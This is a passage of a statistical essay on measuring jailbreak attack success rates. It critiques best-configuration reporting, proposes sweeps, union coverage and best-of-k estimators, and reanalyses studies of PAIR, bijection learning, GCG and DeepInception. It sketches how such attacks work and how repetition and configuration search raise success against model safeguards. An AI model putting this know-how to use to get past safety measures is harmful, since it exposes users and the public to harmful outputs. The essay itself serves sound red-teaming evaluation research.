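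That distinction is sound, because if a developer releases the variant it tested, users get whatever part of the advantage was real. LMArena's other argument, that the confidence intervals of the two identical submissions overlap, is weaker. The overlap means that the difference could be due to chance, but a developer that keeps the higher score benefits from such chance differences. If the published intervals of roughly ±21 points are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. The better of two identical submissions would then be about six points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. More votes shrink both figures, which explains much of the disagreement between the two sides. LMArena also promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

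An ASR measured on a fixed list of requests is not updated with new data after publication, so any luck in the original result remains in the figure that later papers quote.

### Two attacks and their configurations

Maple and colleagues measured how much better the best configuration can do than the rest. They drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests, keeping the proportions of its seven harm categories, and used HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. They ran PAIR on two small open models, using its nine combinations of template and number of rounds. They also tested bijection learning, which teaches the target an encoding by example and then sends the request in encoded form. They varied two of its many settings, with six values each, and ran the resulting 36 configurations on three small open models, for 3,600 responses per model.

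They propose two measures to stand beside the best ASR. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

The VSM is one minus the ratio of the mean success rate to the best. It is zero when all configurations do equally well and approaches one when a single configuration accounts for nearly all the successes. A VSM of 0.8 means that the average configuration achieves a fifth of the headline rate. The second measure, union coverage, is the share of requests for which at least one configuration succeeded.

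| Attack and target model | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

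In every row, the best rate is far above the mean and at least 18 points below the union. A reader who saw only "81%" would not guess that the average configuration broke about 16% of the requests, or that every request was broken by at least one configuration.

Luck probably explains little of the 29-point gap between the best rate and the overall mean. On Mistral, the three PAIR templates scored 53%, 55% and 69% with three rounds, an average of 59%. They averaged only 20% with one round and 40% with two, and including those shorter runs in the overall mean accounts for 19 of the 29 points. The other ten come from the choice of template. If the templates were equally good, the best of three would still be expected to score about 63%, so luck may account for a few of those ten points.

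The VSM does not separate the two parts, however. Fifty identical configurations with a true rate of 20%, tested on 50 requests each, would have a VSM of about 0.4 from luck alone, nearly the value for PAIR on Mistral. With the numbers of configurations and requests that Maple and colleagues used on Mistral, luck alone would give roughly 0.15 for PAIR and a third for bijection learning. The reported values are well above these, but in a smaller test luck could easily account for most of the VSM.

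### Sensitivity depends on the grid

A larger difficulty is that the mean covers whatever configurations the researchers decided to include. Nobody who wanted PAIR to succeed would stop after one round if three were available. Leaving out the shorter runs lowers its VSM on Mistral from 0.425 to 0.145, without any change in the attack or in its best result. The published grids allow several such tests:

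| Configurations included | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral, all 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 |
| Three rounds only | 69% | 59.0% | 0.145 |
| Bijection learning on Mistral, all 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 |
| Strongest row of the grid only | 81% | 65.7% | 0.19 |
| Bijection learning on Qwen, all 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 |
| Without the four rows that never worked | 52% | 21.3% | 0.59 |
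| Bijection learning on Llama, all 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 |
| Without the four rows that never worked | 17% | 8.1% | 0.52 |

On Qwen and Llama, 24 of the 36 configurations had no successful attacks. A researcher could bring the VSM as close to one as desired by adding more such configurations, or lower it by removing some. Maple and colleagues say that the mean should refer to an explicit distribution over configurations, and drawing them at random from a range declared in advance would make the mean well defined. Without such a distribution, a VSM of 0.8 for one attack and 0.3 for another may show only that one team tried a wider range of configurations.

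By Maple and colleagues' definition of the setting, the strongest row leaves all 26 characters unchanged, so the request is not encoded. If that is right, the 81% on Mistral is the rate for a readable request that follows some examples. It should first be compared with the rate for the same request sent on its own, which they do not report. Some of the failures elsewhere in the grid may also come from small models that could not follow the encoding, rather than from refusals.

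### How many requests are within reach

Union coverage is less sensitive to changes in the grid. Adding a configuration never lowers it, and adding a useless one leaves it unchanged. It also contains information that a list of rates does not. Some papers publish an ASR for every setting tested. Maple and colleagues credit one such paper, on an attack called CodeAttack, with showing that the choice of programming language moved the attack's success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%. But rates of 53%, 55% and 69% are compatible with a union from 69% to 100%, depending on whether the configurations broke the same requests. Readers need the outcome for each request to calculate the union.

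The union of the three templates has a higher success rate than the best single template, but it also includes more attempts, since each template is a new run against the same request. Maple and colleagues take the gap between the two rates as evidence that the templates complement one another, each breaking requests that the others miss. With some randomness in the responses, though, three runs of a single template would also break different requests. If the outcomes under the three templates were independent, each with its published rate, the unions on Mistral would be about 49%, 79% and 93% after one, two and three rounds. The reported unions are 48%, 75% and 88%. The templates therefore overlap slightly more than independent runs would, and the data give no sign that one template is especially good where another fails.

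The right control is to run the best configuration as many times as there are configurations in the union. Maple and colleagues do not report one, and their figures are consistent with a wide range of results for it. Three runs of the strongest template at three rounds would break 69% of the requests if every run broke the same ones, and about 97% if every request had a 69% chance on each run. The observed 88% lies between the two. If the control also reached 88%, the variety of templates would have added nothing beyond repetition.

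Repetition alone can substantially raise the attack success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. Their automated judge counted no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it counted at least one success on half of the requests.

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. In the bijection grid for Llama, the judge counted 97 successes among 3,600 responses, spread over 43 requests. If it mistakenly flagged 1% of failures, about 35 of those 97 would be false, and some of the 43 requests would have no real success. The judge's actual error rate may well be lower.

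The missing control matters less to a defender. If a request succeeded with the third template, an attacker can get it answered, whether the template or the third try was responsible, and the fix is probably the same. The control matters for testing the claim that varying an attack works better than repeating it.

### Whether attackers use the best configuration

The most serious objection, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge, is that an attacker who wants a harmful answer will use the configuration that works best. On this view, the best ASR is the realistic figure, and averaging in settings that fail only makes a model look safer than it is. They agree that the best ASR correctly summarizes the strongest configuration tested, and they don't want researchers to drop it. But they reply that the best ASR alone doesn't show whether an attack works at almost any setting or only after a long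 search, or whether its configurations together reach far more requests than the best one does.

The reply makes a convincing case for union coverage because it builds on the objector's own premise of a capable attacker. An attacker who can choose the best configuration can usually also try the next one when that fails. The reply's case for the mean is less complete. A low mean is reassuring only if the attacker cannot tell which configuration is best, and Maple and colleagues don't argue that directly.

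Their own results provide some evidence on it. For PAIR, the same template with three rounds was best on both models, so an attacker who had practised on one would have chosen correctly on the other. For bijection learning, an attacker who copied the setting that scored 81% on Mistral would have scored 37% on Qwen, where the best was 52%, and 1% on Llama, where the best was 17%. The attacker could search for a better setting on Llama itself, but anyone who runs all 36 configurations on the requests they care about already has the union of the configurations' successes.

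The choice of configuration also affects comparisons between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B, another old model: DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, and an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. Under the original settings, rewriting succeeded on 64% of 50 requests and DeepInception on 32%. They then gave DeepInception five responses per request instead of one and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%, so rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The size of this reversal is uncertain because the revision changed both the number of responses and the structure of the search, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs. If each attack is represented by its best configuration, the two are almost level, but rewriting needed up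 to 25 responses per request and DeepInception needed five.

Maple and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which one attack has a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and another has a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. Those figures imply mean ASRs of 16% and 40%. The first attack is stronger for an attacker who knows the right setting in advance, but if the two grids are comparable, the second is stronger for one who has to guess.

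The best configuration's rate can therefore overstate an attack's typical performance and understate its worst case in the same experiment. On Llama, bijection learning's headline rate of 17% is more than six times the mean of 2.7% across the grid, but the 36 configurations together succeeded on 43% of requests. A developer who took 17% as the worst case would have overlooked up to 26 of the 100 requests, and testing more configurations could only have raised that number.

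## Random samples and full sweeps, with a case of hand-picked anchor pairs

The 17% headline rate for bijection learning on Llama can be interpreted only alongside the other 35 rates in its grid. To provide that context, researchers can run every configuration in a stated grid (a full sweep) or draw configurations at random from a stated range, and report every result. Either way, they don't choose which configuration represents the attack after seeing the results. A full sweep usually takes more compute, while a random sample also supports conclusions about untested configurations.

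### What a full sweep settles

A full sweep gives the whole distribution of measured rates over the grid. Readers can find the mean, the median, the best rate and the share of configurations above any threshold, and can see whether the published setting was typical. Sometimes the rates differ so little that reporting only the best one would add little bias. Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran an attack that changes only the model's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The one-shot ASR varied little across configurations on sets of 100 and 160 prompts, although it rose more clearly with temperature on Llama 2 7B Chat.

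Each rate in a sweep is still a noisy measurement. Fifty configurations that all have a true rate of 20%, tested on 50 requests each, would typically spread from about 8% to 33%. A sweep therefore makes configurations look more varied than they are, and its best rate is still subject to the winner's curse. Researchers can correct the spread approximately by subtraction:

variance of the true rates ≈ variance of the measured rates − average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*,

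where *p* is a configuration's measured rate and *m* is the number of requests. If the measured rates average 20% with a standard deviation of eight points, on 50 requests each, the true rates have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, and noise accounts for about half of the variance. (When all configurations share one list of requests, this subtracts too much, because an easy list raises every rate together.)

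The results also cover only the configurations in the chosen grid. If Maple and colleagues had added a third setting with six values to their bijection grid, they would have needed 21,600 responses per model instead of 3,600. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) addresses this problem for ordinary benchmarks. It treats the results as a table with a row for each prompt template and a column for each question, and aims to estimate the distribution of the row averages from less than 5% of the cells. With 100 questions, 5% is only five responses per template, too few to judge any template separately, so the estimate has to combine information across the table. This is harder for jailbreaks that rarely succeed, because at a success rate of 3%, five attempts will all fail 86% of the time.

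### What a random sample gives

Suppose an attack has thousands of possible configurations. A team draws 50 at random, runs them all on the same requests and publishes all 50 success rates. The average of these rates is an unbiased estimate of the mean over all the configurations. If the rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is 2.8 points. This precision depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the total number of configurations. Because every configuration runs on the same requests, drawing more configurations does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of requests.

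A random sample also gives intervals for quantiles without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. With 50 draws, the interval from the 18th lowest rate to the 33rd lowest contains the true median at least 95% of the time. For the whole distribution at once, Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, give a standard band with a simple formula. With confidence 1 − α, the share of configurations below any given rate differs from the share in the sample by at most

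ε = √( ln(2/α) / (2*m*) ),

where *m* is now the number of configurations drawn. With 50 draws and 95% confidence, ε is 19 percentage points, and bringing it down to five points would take 738 draws. The band is wide because it covers every threshold simultaneously. An interval for a single threshold is narrower. (Both describe measured rates, so the noise in each rate is still there.)

To see how likely a sample is to include a strong configuration, take the best fraction *q* of the range. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that *m* draws include at least one member is

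1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) uses this formula for a target that fills 1% of a search space. Hyper-parameters are the settings researchers choose before training a model, and searching for good ones is the same problem as searching for a good attack configuration.

| Target | Chance with 10 draws | Chance with 50 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
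|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| Top 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 29 |
| Top 5% | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 39% | 299 |

Reaching 95% coverage takes about 3/*q* draws. In a small grid, drawing without repeats gives slightly higher coverage than the formula does. Ten draws from the 36 bijection settings would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the six settings in the strongest row on Mistral, but a 28% chance of including the setting that scored 81%.

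A sample may include a strong configuration that the team fails to recognise, because a weaker one can score higher by luck. A configuration in the top 5% may also have a low success rate, since the top 5% is only a rank. If one configuration in 10,000 succeeds on every request and the rest succeed on none, 50 random draws will almost certainly miss it, and the team will report that the attack fails.

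A skilled person choosing by hand may find such a setting sooner. Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with an earlier expert-guided search over as many as 32 settings of a type of neural network. The experts had used an average of 41 trials per data set, and the random search used 128. The random search found a worse model on three of the eight data sets, an equally good one on four and a better one on the last. Hand-tuning can therefore be the better method for a team that wants the strongest attack. But the rates from a hand-tuned search don't represent any stated range of configurations, so the team needs a separate random sample to estimate how the attack usually performs.

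Random draws can also use a fixed budget better than a grid. Nine runs on a grid over two settings try only three values of each, while nine random draws try nine. This helps when only one of the settings affects the result. Random draws are also independent, so researchers can add more or stop early without redesigning the experiment. They should not stop in response to a high rate, since that would push the average up.

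### Expected-best curves

Readers can better interpret a reported attack success rate of 60% if they know how many configurations the team tried. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) propose reporting the expected best result as a function of that number. They developed the method for training language models, where teams with large computing budgets can try many more settings than teams with small ones. In their example, a simple classifier had a better expected best result than a neural network when each got fewer than about ten random trials, but the neural network did better with more.

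Two attacks can swap ranks in the same way. Suppose a fifth of attack A's configurations succeed on 80% of requests and the rest never succeed, while half of attack B's succeed on 50% and the other half on 30%. The mean success rate is 16% for A and 40% for B. If a team tries *n* random configurations and keeps the best, the expected success rate is 80 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) percent for A and 50 − 20 × 0.5^*n* percent for B.

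| Configurations tried | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 3 | 39% | 48% |
| 4 | 47% | 49% |
| 5 | 54% | 49% |
| 10 | 71% | 50% |

B is the stronger attack for anyone who tries up to four configurations, and A is stronger for anyone who tries more. A table of best rates would show only A's 80% and B's 50%.

Researchers don't need to repeat the search to draw such a curve. They can estimate it from the *B* random configurations they ran anyway. With the measured rates sorted from the lowest, *v*(1), to the highest, *v*(*B*), the estimate that Dodge and colleagues propose is

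expected best of *n* ≈ sum over *i* of *v*(*i*) × [ (*i*/*B*)^*n* − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)^*n* ].

The weight on each rate is the chance that it is the highest of *n* draws from the sample, with repeats allowed. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average and gave an unbiased alternative, which averages the maximum over every set of *n* different configurations. The three PAIR templates with three rounds on Mistral, which scored 53%, 55% and 69%, are enough to show the difference:

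| Templates tried | Estimate with repeats | Estimate without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 62.6% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 69.0% |

For an attacker who has exactly these three templates, the column without repeats is correct, since trying all three must turn up the 69%. If the three were a random sample of many possible templates, both columns would be estimates, and the unbiased one would not necessarily be the better choice. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased estimate varies more from sample to sample. They still recommend the original estimate, which was closer to the truth on average in their simulations. When they compared two real models, using the unbiased one led to the wrong choice more often.

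The number of configurations sampled matters more than the choice of formula. Lourie and colleagues compared two classifiers using samples of 25 trials each. In one sample, the second classifier overtook the first after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the formula, and in another it never did. Resampling the same data to get an interval (the bootstrap) doesn't make up for a small sample. Tang and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Lourie and colleagues built confidence bands that do have the stated coverage, and found that a useful upper limit on the best of *k* required about 6.25 × *k* random trials at 80% confidence. That figure comes from one model and task. If it held for attacks, 50 configurations would support a curve out to about the best of eight.

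The curve is also harder to interpret for attack success rates because it uses measured rates. The best measured rate tends to rise with the number of configurations tried, even when all of them are equally good. A rising curve can therefore reflect luck alone unless the team tests each configuration on many requests or measures each winner again on new requests.

Dodge and colleagues make no claim about searches larger than the one they ran. Forecasting larger searches requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution. Two studies have made such forecasts for queries rather than configurations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful response for each query in a random sample. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries whose chance is at most τ, then the probability that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*,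 which is the coverage formula again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports useful forecasts even for thresholds so high that fewer than one query in *m* exceeds them, where *m* is the size of the evaluation sample. The forecasts depended heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. A log-normal curve that was moderately too low at the extremes gave frequencies that were far too low. Both methods rely on random samples, because a tail fitted to hand-picked queries or configurations would reflect how they were picked.

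### Fifty pairs of anchor prompts

Oh and Attie (2026), in *Squish and Release*, chose one configuration from early results and later sampled others at random to see whether the choice had biased their findings. They tested OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, on a benchmark of 500 chains of five escalating prompts. Each chain is built on a false premise from a different field. The second prompt treats the premise as an assumption in a professional task, and the fifth asks for a formal legal document that asserts it. The model sometimes objects at the second prompt but usually goes along with the premise at the fifth.

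To bring the objection back, Oh and Attie record the activations (the model's internal numerical state) in the top eight of the model's 32 layers as it processes an anchor prompt, usually the second prompt of a chain where the model objected. They then insert these activations while the model processes the fifth prompt of another chain, and count that chain as released if the response is no longer fully compliant. The release rate measures how often detection of a false premise returns, not how often a jailbreak succeeds, but choosing anchors raises the same selection problem as choosing an attack template.

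The main experiment averages the activations from two anchors, chain 183 (epidemiology) and chain 377 (antitrust economics). Oh and Attie chose these two because they had the strongest detection among the 12 chains in a pilot. The pair released 47 of 50 chains (94%) in a small test and 310 of 500 (62%) on the full benchmark.

To address possible selection bias, they tested 50 pairs that they describe as randomly sampled, each on 50 chains. They call this a sweep, but with 172 candidate anchors there are 172 × 171 / 2 = 14,706 possible pairs, so it is a sample of about 0.3% of them. If the pairs really were random, the sample gives these shares, with exact 95% intervals:

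| Release rate on 50 chains | Pairs | Share of pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 3 | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| From 10% to under 80% | 30 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| Less than 10% | 17 | 34% | 21% to 49% |

Oh and Attie call the distribution bimodal and mention only the top and bottom groups. Subtracting those groups from the total gives the middle row, which contains most of the pairs, so the counts alone don't show two separate clusters.

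The chosen pair is in the sweep and ranks at the top. A random sample of 50 from the 14,706 possible pairs would include it about once in 300 tries, so it was probably included by design. Of the other 49 pairs, two (4%, with an interval from 0.5% to 14%) released at least 80% of the 50 chains. That interval corresponds to about 70 to 2,100 of all possible pairs, so the chosen pair is unusual but unlikely to be unique.

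The published counts also put the mean release rate of the other 49 pairs between 10% and 54%. Of those pairs, one released 44 chains, one released 45, 30 released between five and 39, and 17 released at most four. The chosen pair's rate of 94% is at least 40 points above their mean.

Luck alone could not have produced so wide a spread. With 50 chains per pair, the standard error of a rate is at most 7.1 points. If all 50 pairs were equally good, the expected gap between the best and worst would be at most about 2 × 2.25 × 7.1 = 32 points, where 2.25 is the expected maximum of 50 standard normal draws. The actual gap was at least 92 points, from 94% down to 2% or less. No single true rate fits both ends of that range. If every pair had a true rate of 10%, for example, results like those of the 17 weakest pairs would be common, but a pair would release 44 or more chains less than once in 10^30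 trials.

The model's responses also didn't vary at random, because Oh and Attie used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. A repeat should therefore give the same responses. If every pair faced the same 50 chains, the best pair released at least 45 chains that neither of the two listed pairs at 2% released. The choice of anchors makes a large, real difference, at least on those chains.

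### What the sweep leaves open

The sweep is much less informative about the best pair. Fifty random pairs have a 92% chance of including at least one of the top 5% (735 pairs), but only a 39% chance of including one of the top 1% and a 5% chance of including one of the top 0.1%. Testing every pair with 50 chains each would take 735,300 graded responses, and Oh and Attie graded by hand.

The size of the pool is uncertain. The paper refers to 172 chains on which the model detected the false premise, but its description of the benchmark counts only 52 such chains at the second prompt. The paper doesn't reconcile the two numbers. The 172 may include responses that hedged and then complied. The pilot offers some support for this, since it lists 12 chains as confirmed detections but grades three of them as partial compliance and one as full compliance at the second prompt. With 52 anchors there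 would be only 1,326 pairs, but 50 random draws would still include the chosen pair only 4% of the time. The intervals for the shares would hardly change, but they would describe a different population.

Single anchors could make pairs unnecessary. Oh and Attie planned to test all 172 anchors individually and rank them, and had finished ten. Two of those reached 94%, matching the best pair. They don't say how they picked the ten, but even a random ten would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of the top 5% of anchors. Ranking all 172 on 50 chains would take 8,600 graded responses, about three and a half times the work of the 50-pair sweep.

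Oh and Attie also wrote seven anchor prompts themselves rather than taking them from the benchmark. Two released none of the 50 chains, one released 92%, and four tied at 94%. The paper attributes this ceiling to three chains that no anchor released, so the small test could not distinguish among the best anchors. Oh and Attie ran one of the four on all 500 chains, and it released 383 (76.6%). They described it as the strongest, although it had only tied. Without full runs of the other three, we can't tell whether any of them would have released more.

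Bergstra and Bengio faced the same problem with nearly tied models. They averaged the models' test scores, weighting each score by the estimated probability that its model is truly the best. With four identical scores, each anchor would get a weight of about a quarter, so this method would require all four full runs.

### From 94% to 62%

The chosen pair lost 32 points between the small test and the full benchmark. Part of the fall could be the winner's curse, and part could come from the change of chains. If the 50 chains belong to the 500, as the numbering of the three resistant chains suggests, subtraction gives the rate on the other 450:

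| | 50 chains | All 500 chains | Other 450 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen pair | 47 (94%) | 310 (62.0%) | 263 (58.4%) |
| Anchor written for the purpose | 47 (94%) | 383 (76.6%) | 336 (74.7%) |

Suppose first that the 50 were a random sample of the 500. A pair that releases 62% of the full set would then release 47 or more of the 50 less than once in a million samples. Picking the best of many pairs makes such a score more likely, but still improbable. Even if all 14,706 pairs had a true rate of 62% and each were tested on its own 50 chains, the chance that any would reach 47 is below 1%. The best of 50 such pairs would score about 77% on average, so luck would account for some 15 of the 32 points. That is a generous allowance for luck, because the pairs were not equally good. If the pair was fixed after the 12-chain pilot and before the 50-chain test, its 94% contains no winner's curse.

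Most of the fall must therefore have another cause. The obvious explanation is that the 50 chains were easier than the rest. The purpose-written anchor's results also suggest this. Its success rate fell by 17 points, and at its full-set rate it would get 47 successes on a random 50 chains only about once in a thousand samples. The paper doesn't explain how the 50 chains were chosen.

Another result complicates this explanation. In an experiment to find which layers mattered, inserting activations into the same top eight layers released 468 of the full 500 chains (93.6%). Oh and Attie don't say which anchor they used there, and they later call 76.6% the best release rate so far. If 93.6% is comparable, some anchor does as well on the full benchmark as the best ones did on the 50 chains. The drop for the chosen pair may then be due more to how well that pair suits different chains, or to a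 change in procedure or grading.

Existing data could narrow this down. Because decoding was greedy, the full run should reproduce the small test's results on the 50 chains they share. If the chosen pair again released 47 of those 50, the fall lies entirely in the other 450 chains. If it released fewer, something else changed between the runs. A further test would be to run ten unselected pairs on all 500 chains, which would require grading 5,000 responses. A similar fall in their rates would suggest that the chains caused the drop, while a much smaller one would suggest that the chosen pair was specially suited to the original 50. On those 50 chains, the chosen pair's rate was at least 40 points above the average of the others, but no published result shows how much of that lead remains on the full benchmark.

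Drawing a separate random sample of 50 chains from the full 500 for each of the 50 pairs would have avoided some of this difficulty with no extra grading. The average over all 2,500 results would then have been an unbiased estimate of the typical pair's rate on the full benchmark, though comparisons between individual pairs would have been somewhat noisier.

### One pair with two release rates

The paper gives a second full-benchmark rate for the chosen pair. In a control experiment, Oh and Attie compared activations from the false-premise prompts of chains 183 and 377 with activations from matching prompts whose premises were true. The true-premise version released none of the 500 chains, which is good evidence that inserting arbitrary activations isn't enough. The false-premise version released 227, or 45.4%. But it used the same two chains, prompts and 500 targets as the experiment that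 released 310, and greedy decoding should have made the results identical.

The paper does not explain the difference, but its counts suggest a possible reason. The 310 responses are 218 full detections and 92 partial ones. The paper also says that 135 chains went from compliance to full detection, and 135 + 92 is exactly 227. The two rates may therefore come from the same responses, with the lower one leaving out 83 chains that reached full detection but had not fully complied beforehand. If so, 45.4% is the better estimate of the insertion's effect, because the 62% includes chains that needed less help or none.

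The baseline figures can't confirm this because they conflict. Compliance at the fifth prompt is 99.8% in the abstract but 89.6% in the text, and a figure caption reports 37 chains (7.4%) that still showed detection. If compliance were 99.8%, there would be almost no chains to leave out, but the 37 detections could account for some of the 83, and partial responses for the rest.

The counting rule also determines whether the discovered pair or the purpose-written anchor does better. Oh and Attie conclude that writing an anchor works better than discovering one, with success rates of 76.6% and 62%. Of the 383 chains that the written anchor released, 63 went from compliance to full detection and 320 recovered only partially. The paper's grading scheme treats a partial response as a failure, because the model hedges and then produces the document anyway. If only chains that went from compliance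 to full detection count, the discovered pair succeeds on 135 of 500 (27.0%) and the written anchor on 63 (12.6%).

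## Counting a request as broken when any attempt succeeds

A study can also raise its attack success rate (ASR) by giving each request more attempts. The best-of-*k* ASR, which counts a request as broken when any of *k* attempts succeeds, cannot fall as *k* grows. It is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it is misleading when compared with a rate based on fewer attempts or when the judge makes mistakes.

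### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with chance *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Averaging over requests gives

best-of-*k* ASR = E[ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* ].

With *k* = 1, this is the average of *p*, or the one-shot ASR. For larger *k*, it also depends on how much *p* varies between requests. All four lists in this table have a one-shot ASR of 1%.

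| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first row is the highest because extra attempts add less and less to a request that already succeeds often. Putting the average *p* into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, which real results can fall far below. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent unaltered HarmBench requests to four small open models up to 1,000 times each. These are their results at a temperature of 1.0:

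| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

If each attempt had a 12% chance of breaking any given request on Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts would break 72% of requests. The measured figure is 31%, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of requests.

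The best-of-*k* ASR can also change while the average *p* stays the same. In the sampling-settings experiment mentioned earlier, where the one-shot ASR varied little, Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 responses per request at each setting. The best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. The two changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but for the second group, the small chance per attempt made at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

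### Estimating the rate from a log of attempts

Researchers observe *c* successes in *n* attempts on each request, so the obvious estimate of the best-of-*k* ASR replaces *p* in the formula with *c*/*n*. When *k* is above one, this estimate is too low on average, because random variation in *c*/*n* lowers it in the same way that differences in *p* between requests lower the best-of-*k* ASR.

A better estimate for each request is

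1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero when *b* exceeds *a*. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, credit the formula to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on language models that write code, where the question is whether any of several programs works.

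The formula gives the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts, drawn from the *n* in the log, that contain at least one success. Each set, taken without regard to the results, is a fair run of a best-of-*k* test, so its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The average over all the sets has the same expected value, which makes the estimate unbiased. (Tang and colleagues' estimate of the best of several configurations uses the same argument.)

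If a request has one success in *n* = 100 attempts, half of all possible sets of 50 attempts include that success, so the unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in *k* = 50 attempts is 50%. The obvious method, 1 − (1 − 0.01)^*k*, gives 39.5%. For *k* = 100, the two estimates are 100% and 63%. The unbiased estimate for a single request is very noisy when *k* is close to *n*, but averaging over many requests reduces the noise.

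The formula requires researchers to fix the number of attempts per request in advance, at *k* or more. If they stop at the first success, they can instead count the requests that succeeded within the first *k* attempts. They should also use this count when each attempt builds on the one before, as in PAIR, because the tenth attempt then has a different chance of success from the first.

### A comparison of 392 attempts with one

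A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues compared two attacks with very different budgets on Llama 2 13B. One was the attack that changes only the sampling settings, which the paper introduced. The other was GCG, an older attack that searches step by step for a string to add to the request. They reported ASRs of 0.89 for the new attack and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how each attack's success rate was measured. The new attack drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and a separate judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG ran for 500 steps and then produced one response. The new attack's figure is therefore close to a best-of-392 ASR, while GCG's is a one-shot ASR.

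If every request had the same chance of success on every attempt, a 0.56% chance would be enough to break 89% of requests within 392 attempts. The true average was probably much higher, since a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at most settings when Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 chat models. That is below GCG's 31%, but the two figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that GCG was the better attack at one attempt. Comparing 89% with 31% doesn't show that GCG was the worse attack either, because the 89% allows 392 attempts per request. To even out the comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 of the 500 strings it produced during its run succeeds.

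The number of attempts also affected the reversal that Nguyen and colleagues found on Vicuna 7B. DeepInception's ASR rose from 32% to 66% with five responses per request instead of one. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each independent attempt, five attempts would have given 85%, so repetition alone could explain the rise.

Attacks that sample the same number of responses can use very different amounts of computation. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one step of GCG's search on Llama 3.1 8B takes about 92 times as much computation as sampling a response of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that ratio, the 500 steps in the comparison above would take as much computation as about 46,000 responses. GCG had far fewer chances to succeed than the other attack, but probably used over a hundred times as much computation. Someone attacking a commercial service may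 care most about the number of queries, while someone with a copy of the model may care most about computation. A comparison should hold fixed whichever resource limits the attacker in its threat model, and report the other.

### Repeating the plain request

Even when two attacks have equal budgets, most of their success may come from repetition. The control run described earlier for screened requests can show how much of it does, provided the plain request gets as many attempts as the attack.

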